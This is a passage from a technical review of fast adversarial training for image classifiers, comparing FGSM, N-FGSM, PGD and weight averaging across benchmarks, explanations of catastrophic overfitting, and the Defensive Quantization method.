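The average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. While the learning rate is high, the weights jump around from batch to batch, and averaging cancels much of this noise. The averaged network can therefore be accurate and robust in the middle of training, before the current weights overfit. Consistent with this account, plain PGD training has the higher clean accuracy in the benchmark (85.35% against 82.36%), which is typical of a network from late in training.

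The gain from averaging varies, so readers can't add a fixed amount to any unaveraged baseline. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, averaging added 5.5 points to PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it added 2.7. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists one large network at 62.54% with averaging and 61.56% without. That network also trained on extra data, which tends to reduce overfitting and so leaves less of it for averaging to correct.

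Averaging can also fail in the many networks that have batch normalization layers, which store running statistics of the activations. Pan found that averaged weights performed no better than chance with outdated statistics, and had to recompute the statistics from 4,096 training images before analysing the averaged networks. A similar mistake in a baseline would make it look as if averaging does not work.

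### How checkpoint selection flatters FGSM training

In the benchmark, plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same type of network with FGSM at the same budget and measured 0.00%, with a clean accuracy of 85.21%. They evaluated their network after catastrophic overfitting, whereas the benchmark used one from before it.

Pan retrained the FGSM baseline under the benchmark's protocol, and it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The selection rule never picks a collapsed network if an earlier one was robust. Averaging the weights provides more robust networks to choose from, because the average changes slowly and stays robust for longer. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark in which the current weights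 collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them, and not at all in the other seven.

The benchmark's FGSM score almost certainly comes from an averaged network saved well before the end of training. That would also explain why FGSM's clean accuracy, 69.17%, is the lowest of the 21 methods. However, the training time of 1,996 seconds covers all 100 epochs, most of which contributed nothing to the saved network.

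Choosing a checkpoint on validation data is legitimate, and a practitioner with a collapsing run would do the same. But it requires a multi-step attack after every epoch, which FGSM training is supposed to avoid. The FGSM baseline's robust accuracy will be near zero if an author reports the final network, and may be near 37% if they report the best checkpoint. A new defence with 30% robust accuracy would easily beat the final network but lose to the best checkpoint.

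Selecting a network by its validation score can also fail. One of Pan's experimental single-step runs scored 59.2% under PGD-10 on the validation images, so the selection rule kept its network. On the test set, that network scored 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. A PGD-10 check on 1,000 images is good at detecting an ordinary collapse but does not guarantee that the network is robust.

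### Three studies of the same network

You and Lee and Teymourian and colleagues compared many of the same methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their results under AutoAttack can stand next to the benchmark's:

| Training method | Pan and Yao (%) | Teymourian and colleagues (%) | You and Lee (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 0.00 | – |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 | 14.15 | 43.34 |
| Free training | 44.34 | 42.10 | 41.38 |
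| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 43.96 | 45.17 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 18.60 | 47.70 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 46.46 | 48.33 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | – | – |

The absolute numbers differ across studies, but the gap between N-FGSM and PGD training is stable. PGD training leads by 2.5 points in Teymourian and colleagues' study, by 3.2 in You and Lee's, and by 2.7 in the benchmark when both methods use averaging. The only exception is the benchmark's plain PGD row, where N-FGSM leads. On CIFAR-10, then, the extra attack steps of PGD training add about three points over N-FGSM, one of the best simple single-step methods.

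FGSM-RS is much less predictable. Teymourian and colleagues report a mean of 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points over three runs. Because accuracy cannot be negative, three runs can only produce that mean and spread if one reaches about 42% and the other two score zero. Their FGSM-RS runs on WideResNet-28, a larger network, all ended at zero. Pan and Yao's runs averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points even after checkpoint selection. A single FGSM-RS run is therefore a poor baseline, since a different seed could reduce a respectable accuracy to zero.

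PGD training results vary little between seeds but more between laboratories. With the same network, dataset and budget, PGD training scored 44.33%, 46.46% and 48.33%, or 50.49% with averaging. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) had already warned about this after testing weight decay, batch size, early stopping and other basic settings. Poor choices greatly reduced robustness, and researchers tend to overlook these settings in favour of the architecture. If a compression defence beats its own PGD baseline by three or four points, the whole margin may come from how its designers trained that baseline.

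### Harder datasets

Pan and Yao repeated their comparison on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and on Tiny-ImageNet with PreActResNet-18, a close variant. The budget was again 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) | Tiny-ImageNet clean (%) | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.50 | 16.62 | 39.99 | 14.87 |
| FGSM-RS | 49.00 | 21.42 | 43.91 | 16.33 |
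| N-FGSM | 53.22 | 24.86 | 47.50 | 18.79 |
| NuAT | 52.63 | 14.41 | 26.63 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 50.47 | 26.64 | 44.80 | 19.88 |
| PGD | 59.11 | 21.44 | 51.37 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62 | 26.90 | 48.07 | 19.77 |

Averaged PGD training is again the most robust method on CIFAR-100, by about a quarter of a point over LIET. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.11 points, which is less than the spread between PGD runs. LIET took 40% of the time PGD training did, so here the claim that a single-step method can match PGD training holds even with averaging. But in exchange, LIET loses about seven points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet.

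Pan and Yao consider the ranking of the methods broadly stable across datasets, but NuAT is a large exception. It is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, but the worst of all 21 methods on CIFAR-100 and one of the two worst on Tiny-ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues found almost the opposite in their ResNet-18 experiments, where NuAT averaged 18.60% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points, but was the best single-step method on CIFAR-100, at 22.19%.

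NuAT probably failed in the benchmark because its penalty was too strong. Pan used a similar penalty in another single-step method and got 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the weight that had worked on CIFAR-10. Reducing the weight to a quarter raised the result to about 26%. Searching for a new weight on each dataset adds training time that the time per run doesn't include.

With a retuned penalty and a safeguard against collapse, Pan's own method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. This is within 0.04 points of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and higher on the other two datasets. Each CIFAR run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training. But the margin on CIFAR-100 is only 0.25 points, and Pan searched over loss weights for the new method while taking the PGD results unchanged from the benchmark. A similar search might have improved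 PGD training by as much.

Teymourian and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a less familiar dataset of small medical images of tissue, and found much larger gaps. N-FGSM, which comes close to PGD training on CIFAR-10, had only 9.15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their method, SORA, was the best of the single-step methods at 38.94%, but PGD-10 training reached 48.41%. Even PGD-2 training, which takes only one more pass per batch than FGSM training, reached 42.36%.

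PGD-2 training is less impressive on CIFAR-10, where it reaches 42.24%, below N-FGSM's 43.96%. But the extra pass makes training more reliable, and PGD-2 training did not collapse in any of their experiments. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM and PGD-10 training were within 0.3 points of each other, so single-step training does not have difficulty with all medical images. The evidence that one step is nearly enough comes mostly from the datasets used to develop the single-step methods.

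### Measured training time

On average, PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 3.4 times as long on CIFAR-100. Based on the number of passes alone, the ratio would be 4 for PGD-7 and 5.5 for PGD-10. Pan and Yao do not state how many attack steps their PGD training used, and the timings are not enough to determine the number.

PGD-7 and PGD-10 are both possible because part of the training time does not grow with the number of attack steps. This fixed part includes loading and augmenting images, updating the weights and perhaps validation. Ten attack steps on 1,000 validation images need roughly a tenth of the computation of an epoch of FGSM training. If Pan and Yao used PGD-7, a fixed time of about 320 seconds per CIFAR-10 run would produce the measured ratio. With PGD-10, it would have to be about 880 seconds, close to half the running time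 of FGSM training.

You and Lee's timings show that training time depends on more than the number of passes. Their 10-step PGD training took 2.34 hours and N-FGSM took 0.58 hours, a ratio of 4.0 instead of the 5.5 expected from pass counts. Training without an attack took 0.57 hours, almost the same as N-FGSM, although N-FGSM needs twice as many passes. FGSM-RS needs the same number of passes as N-FGSM but took 0.86 hours. Pass counts are the better guide to computation, and training times are comparable only within one well-controlled codebase.

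Single-step training is also not always fast. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalises misaligned gradients at neighbouring points, and reported that it narrowed the gap to multi-step training. In the benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, 80% as long as averaged PGD training, and was 2.5 points less robust. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 26% longer than PGD training and was still less robust. Other methods save time but use more memory. For example, FGSM-MEP-CS peaked at 21.2 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for averaged PGD training.

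Fast training became well known through larger speedups than these. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 classifier in 6 minutes that kept 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. They also trained an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours with 43% robust accuracy at 2/255, a much smaller perturbation budget. They reported that Free training took 10 hours and 50 hours, respectively, to reach the same levels.

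The single-step attack accounts for only a small part of the hundredfold speed-up on CIFAR-10. Most of it came from standard techniques for training networks quickly, such as shorter schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, which also work with PGD training. On RobustBench, Wong and colleagues' network has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' considerably larger PGD-trained network. Rice and colleagues later reached 53.42% with PGD training, using early stopping and a network twice as wide as Mądry and colleagues'.

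### Larger networks and extra data

The FastAT Benchmark fixes a small network and a small dataset, so its scores are far below the best known. In April 2026, the leading RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which is 23 points higher than the robust accuracy of averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark. The leading entry used a WideResNet-94-16, which is much larger than ResNet-18, and trained it on 300 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10.

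Some comparisons on RobustBench help to separate the effects of network size and training data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) contributed three networks, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, so the increase in size added nearly eight points. Extra data had a similar effect. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, trained without extra images, reached 57.14%, nine points below the 2021 network of the same design, although the two also differ in other training details. A 2023 network of this design used 50 million images from a better generator and reached 70.69%.

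The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench is another WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 42.66%, compared with 26.90% for averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark.

RobustBench counts synthetic images separately from extra data, so its leaderboard lists the network trained on 300 million of them as using no extra data. The extra-data column alone is therefore not enough to identify comparable entries. Pan and Yao prohibit synthetic images in their benchmark, arguing that a large enough set can blur the boundary between training and test images and make robustness look better than it is.

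Without extra or synthetic images, the most robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench reaches 52.48%, and the most robust network of any size reaches 58.09%. Averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark reaches 50.49%, only two points below the best ResNet-18, so it is a strong baseline for a network of that size. Plain PGD training reaches 44.33%, eight points below the best ResNet-18.

RobustBench labels only two of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries as compressed, and both are pruned, not quantized. One, a ResNet-18 trained without extra data, reaches 40.41% robust accuracy, about ten points less than the uncompressed network with averaged PGD training.

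## Why single-step training can suddenly fail: studies of training runs

An FGSM baseline can lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and suspected that it explained why so many earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary. When the collapse happens depends on the training schedule. With 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it came around epoch 13 in that study, around epoch 23 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, and at epochs 19 to 21 in Pan's study.

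### Checkpoints before and after a collapse

Most training logs record robustness once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how a collapse begins. Pan retrained ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, following Pan and Yao's protocol, and saved the network every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier compared networks one epoch apart.

| Study and interval | Measurement | Before | After |
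|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, 100 batches | PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Pan, 100 batches | Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Pan, 100 batches | Cosine between FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, one epoch | PGD accuracy | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, one epoch | FGSM accuracy | 43.5% | 86.7% |

By the time the cosine reaches zero, the training attack has become almost harmless. The network is then effectively training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy rises.

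A short multi-step attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. When Pan attacked the collapsing network with three steps of size 2/255, the network's measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while PGD-10 was breaking it. This is gradient masking, which Lin and colleagues had observed in 2019 after FGSM training.

Using checkpoints 25 batches apart, Pan found that robustness dropped over about 75 batches. The cosine began to fall earlier, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, while PGD-10 accuracy was still intact. About 16% of the initially robust validation images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin.

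### Does the training loss register the change?

Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that destroys robustness but barely affects the training loss. To test this, Pan took 12 pairs of checkpoints from around the collapse, each consisting of the current weights w and their running average w̄, and measured networks along the straight line between them:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

This is the averaged network at α = 0 and the current network at α = 1. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan recomputed the FGSM attack at every point, so that the loss was the one that would have been used in training.

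The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any path. On the six paths that ended in a collapsed network, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly after α = 0.6. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that training drives the weights neither towards collapse nor away from it, and that they drift there through the random noise of batch updates.

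This conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a network can lower its FGSM loss by making the attack weaker. It is also hard to reconcile with the FGSM accuracy Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured, since a network that correctly classifies twice as many FGSM images should have a much lower FGSM loss.

Label smoothing may explain part of the discrepancy. Pan's protocol uses a smoothing strength of 0.4, so the training targets give some probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, even predictions that match these targets exactly have a loss of about 1.4, and random guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.8 is 0.14, or about 15% of the range between those two values. The loss is therefore less flat than it looks from the percentage, though robustness still changes far more.

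Pan also argues that a running average cancels the drift, but the mathematics inconsistently assumes that the displacement is statistically steady and yet keeps growing. If the displacement is a random walk with variance σ²T after T steps, its average over those steps has a variance of about σ²T/3, which also grows. Averaging makes the weights lag behind such a drift but doesn't cancel it. A lag would explain why the averaged weights collapsed several epochs late in some runs, but not why they never collapsed in others.

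### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy relies on the averaged network being robust. After each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. Pan chose 8 points because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6.

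Pan tested the reset on a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without resets, accuracy under AutoAttack collapsed to about 7.5% in two of four CIFAR-10 runs and averaged 50.67% in the other two. With resets, it was between 50.19% and 50.61% in all four runs. Only one of these runs triggered a reset, so the other three would have avoided collapse without it. Pan calculates that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

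The controls on the rescued run are more convincing. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, detection missed the first bad epoch. The run was reset one epoch later, to an average that was already damaged, and ended at 7.94%. A reset at epoch 18 with no detection gave 49.99%. The reset itself therefore rescues the run, provided it comes in time.

It does not fix plain FGSM training, where it gave 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what averaging and checkpoint selection achieve on their own. A continuous pull towards the average gave 0.00%. Without a limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to drift in a persistent direction, which moves the average too. But the checkpoints and interpolation used to support the random-drift account also came from plain FGSM training, whose drift is not random by Pan's own description.

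### Local linearity and GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the failure to the shape of the loss surface. They use gradient alignment to measure how close to linear the loss is within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, and it equals 1 for a linear loss. In their FGSM run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which training collapsed.

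They traced the mechanism in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which collapsed in the same way at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive. The gradient then passed through different positions than on the clean image, which brought the cosine between the two gradients close to zero. Setting this one filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, however, they could not find particular filters responsible.

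If long steps over a curved surface cause the collapse, shorter steps should prevent it. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost the same as FGSM-RS (45.60%) and well above FGSM with the full step (36.35%), all with early stopping. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also supports this explanation. It finds that adding noise to the image prevents collapse by making the loss more linear. De Jorge and colleagues had described the noise as data augmentation, but the paper finds that it does not work that way.

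GradAlign adds a penalty on misalignment to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

Here η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than FGSM training. With it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. FGSM-RS fell to 0% at 10/255, and Free training and PGD-2 training also collapsed at larger budgets.

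Later studies could not always reproduce this stability. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255. A different penalty weight or schedule might explain the collapse. On PathMNIST, the dataset of tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights at 8/255 and never got more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10.

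Two other remedies focus on the size of the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* sorted CIFAR-10 images by gradient norm, trained on each group separately, and found that the groups with large gradients collapsed first as the step grew. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute the collapse to small gradient entries and leave those pixels unchanged. The two claims are compatible because the first compares images and the second compares pixels within an image. Moving a pixel with a tiny gradient is expected to raise the loss only slightly, and Teymourian and colleagues show that curvature can easily outweigh that gain, so that the step lowers the loss.

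### Overfitting to one step length, and SORA

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the bend in the loss surface to the fixed length of the training step, a problem they call epsilon overfitting. If they are right, accuracy should rise and fall as the FGSM step length changes, and it does in their tests of CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255.

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM (%) | FGSM-trained, under PGD (%) | PGD-10-trained, under FGSM (%) | PGD-10-trained, under PGD (%) |
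|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 70.87 | 70.50 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.14 | 63.10 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 50.86 | 45.94 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.66 | 30.32 |

The FGSM-trained network does much worse against a step of 3/255 than against one of 5/255, which should be impossible if FGSM were finding the worst perturbation in each budget. This is hard to reconcile with Pan's result, because a network that one short step can fool should not keep 86% accuracy against three steps of 2/255. Pan tested networks within a few hundred batches of the collapse, and the distortion may keep changing after that, which could explain the difference.

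The SORA training method uses the gradients before and after each attack step to adjust the length of later steps. The cosine between those two gradients, called PertAlign, also gives a warning of collapse with almost no extra computation. In one run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment dropped at the same time as PertAlign but requires extra passes to compute. The warning came only about 50 batches ahead, so a program that checks once per epoch would usually miss it.

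Studies disagree about the importance of varied perturbations. Teymourian and colleagues consider variety crucial. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier modified PGD training so that every pixel's perturbation ended at exactly −ε or +ε, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD). Variety is therefore unnecessary when the attack takes many steps, but the test does not establish whether it helps when the attack takes only one.

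In SORA's results, the component that matters most seems to depend on the dataset. On PathMNIST, replacing its random step lengths with fixed ones hardly changed PGD-10 accuracy (45.35% against 45.56%), while removing the adjustment for curvature cut it to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, the adjustment did almost nothing because SORA used the longest permitted range of steps nearly throughout, so the randomness probably prevented collapse there.

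Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA works on every dataset with one group of settings. However, they chose two of those settings on PathMNIST, where SORA has its largest lead. The choice matters, because raising one constant from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced PGD-10 accuracy there from 45.56% to 19.90%. They also searched for better settings for SORA's rivals. A shorter step raised N-FGSM's accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

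### The backdoor account

A backdoor attack trains a network on images that carry a small pattern, called the trigger, so that the network outputs the attacker's chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that catastrophic overfitting works in a similar way, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. The network would infer the class from the perturbation, much as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, had already found that some channels come to detect the attack's signal and dominate those that process the image.

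If this account is right, discouraging class-specific patterns in the perturbations should prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on such patterns to FGSM-RS at 16/255. With the penalty, the collapse did not occur, and accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 14.76%, compared with 0.00% without it.

Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. Perturbations for different classes were clearly separated in the healthy network but overlapped almost completely in the collapsed one, where class triggers should be easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although only FGSM training is supposed to produce triggers.

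Backdoor defences helped temporarily. After a collapse, fine-tuning the whole network on clean images for one epoch allowed adversarial training to resume, but the collapse tended to return. The recurrence fits both the backdoor explanation and Pan's, since drifting weights could leave the robust region again.

As a lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues penalize weights whose magnitudes are far from their layer's average, because collapsed networks had more of these outliers. The table gives results for the final networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

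| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradAlign | 70.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.60 | 31.77 | 10.87 |
| NuAT | 75.29 | 34.85 | 18.06 |
| FGSM-RS with outlier penalty | 74.84 | 36.21 | 15.70 |

The penalty prevents collapse, but NuAT is more robust under AutoAttack. In the tests, an ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping the outliers did so only sometimes.

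Pan's results cast doubt on the idea that a few abnormal weights cause the collapse. In one collapsed network, Pan restored the layers that had changed most to their healthy values. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage appeared to be spread across the network. Outliers could still be the cause if they are scattered over many layers. Removing only the outliers from a collapsed network would be a more direct test.

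Whether single-step training collapses depends on the data as well as the weights. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused a collapse by adding image features that identify the class but are easy to perturb. That may be why a remedy that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on PathMNIST.

Of these explanations, the loss of local linearity has the best support. Three groups measured it using different cosine measures, and two of them saw it begin before robustness fell. It explains how the attack fails, but not why training makes the loss surface less linear. The drift and backdoor accounts offer reasons for that change, but neither is convincing yet.

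### Checking an FGSM baseline

Whichever explanation is right, anyone who uses FGSM training as a baseline has to test it with a many-step attack, preferably AutoAttack for the final result. Wong and colleagues caught collapses during training by running PGD on one small batch of training images, which takes little compute. Testing with FGSM at several smaller perturbation budgets also takes little compute, and accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget is a clear sign that something is wrong.

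Clean accuracy is a less dependable sign of collapse. It rises during collapse on CIFAR-10, but Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had only 36.54% clean accuracy on PathMNIST and 15.98% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with almost no robustness on either.

An undetected collapse in the baseline can distort a comparison in either direction. The baseline may keep more than 80% accuracy under an FGSM test and make a sound defence look weak. Its accuracy under PGD is close to zero, so a defence can beat it there without being strong.

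### Quantized and pruned networks

No published study appears to have tracked catastrophic overfitting in quantized or pruned networks. Among the closest results, *ODG-Q* (2022), a study of robust quantization, found that Free training may do little for the robustness of low-bit networks on CIFAR-10. Either catastrophic overfitting or the networks' limited capacity could be the reason, and final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between them. For pruning, *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training* (2022) acknowledges the risk of catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training and uses early stopping to reduce it, but does not measure how often it occurs.

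Results from full-precision networks give some idea of how compressed ones will behave. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network collapsed, so pruning a network to a small size is unlikely to protect it. Low-bit quantization confines weights to a fixed range, much like the clipping that Zhao and colleagues found only partly effective, so it might also delay a collapse unreliably. To test this, one would need to train the same network at 32, 8 and 4 bits and run a PGD-10 check about every hundred batches.

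## Defensive Quantization compared with both kinds of adversarial training

Defensive Quantization (Lin et al., 2019) is the most thorough early example of a compression defence compared with both single-step and PGD adversarial training. The method rounds a network's activations to between 1 and 5 bits and leaves the weights at full precision. It also adds a penalty to the training loss, meant to stop small changes in the image from growing as they pass through the layers.

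Lin and colleagues designed Defensive Quantization after finding that ordinary quantization made networks easier to fool. They trained VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with FGSM at 8/255. Rounding the activations to 5 bits hardly changed clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy under attack by 25.3 points for VGG-16 and 9.2 for the WideResNet. Li and colleagues find the literature inconsistent on whether quantization makes networks easier to fool.

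### Error amplification

Rounding the colours of an image to fewer bits can erase a small perturbation, so one might expect rounding inside the network to do the same. To see why it did not, Lin and colleagues attacked 128 test images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They then compared the first layer's activations on the clean image, A, with those on the attacked image, A′, using a relative distance:

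D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance at small budgets and increased it above about 3/255, because larger changes more often push an activation across a rounding threshold.

Deeper layers make matters worse because the distance has already grown by the time it reaches them. For VGG-16, Lin and colleagues plotted the distance at the input of each of the 13 convolutional layers:

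| Activations | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| 4-bit | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 6-bit | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 8-bit | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Full precision | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The distance stops growing about halfway through the network at full precision, and nearly stops growing there with 8 bits. With 6 bits or fewer, it keeps growing to the last layer. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect, a term they take from a 2018 paper by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues.

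*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applies this argument to errors from rounding weights. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) applies it to quantized language models on phones and similar devices, where rounding errors would usually cancel out but an adversarial perturbation would combine with them at each layer.

The original evidence is narrower than these uses suggest. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, object that the analysis uses only white-box FGSM against simple activation quantization. The distance also measures how far the activations move but not in which direction, so a large distance does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

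### The Lipschitz penalty

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest k for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how much f can magnify a difference. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 13 layers with a constant of 1.2 could magnify a perturbation by up to 1.2¹³, or about 10.7 times. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the perturbation cannot grow at all.

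For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, the most by which W can stretch any vector. Computing singular values throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues push each matrix towards orthogonality, where all the singular values equal 1:

L = L_CE + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all layers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, each term equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W. A matrix with singular values 1.5 and 0.5 adds 1.25² + 0.75² = 2.125 to the sum. The singular value of 1.5 magnifies perturbations, and training shrinks it, but training also raises the 0.5, which was harmless.

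A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can double a perturbation even if the layer doesn't amplify it. Following earlier work, Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average.

The penalty still guarantees less than the theory suggests. To apply it to a convolution, Lin and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* that the singular values of this matrix can differ greatly from those of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 has a single singular value of 1 when flattened and incurs no avoidable penalty, yet it triples the brightness of a uniform image. The penalty also leaves out batch normalization, which rescales activations after each convolution.

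Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. The networks use ReLU6, which keeps activations between 0 and 6, so one-bit quantization leaves only the levels 0 and 6. Activations of 2.9 and 3.1 then round to 0 and 6. Keeping perturbations small makes such jumps rarer but cannot rule them out. The penalty is therefore best seen as a heuristic, to be judged by measured robustness.

### What the penalty and the rounding each add

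Lin and colleagues trained the WideResNet with three penalty strengths and measured accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, in percent:

| β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| 0.0003 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.0006 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

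Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Without quantization, it raises accuracy by 9.8 points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. Quantization adds at most another 2.7 points, and that is for the best of five quantized networks. Averaged over the five bit widths, quantization lowers accuracy by 1.1 points at the weakest penalty, leaves it unchanged at the middle one and raises it by 1.8 points at the strongest. With only one result per setting, gains this small could be due to chance.

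Lin and colleagues say the gain occurs because coarser rounding removes larger perturbations. The results for the two weaker penalties are consistent with this explanation, since 1 bit does best in both rows, but at the strongest penalty 5 bits does best.

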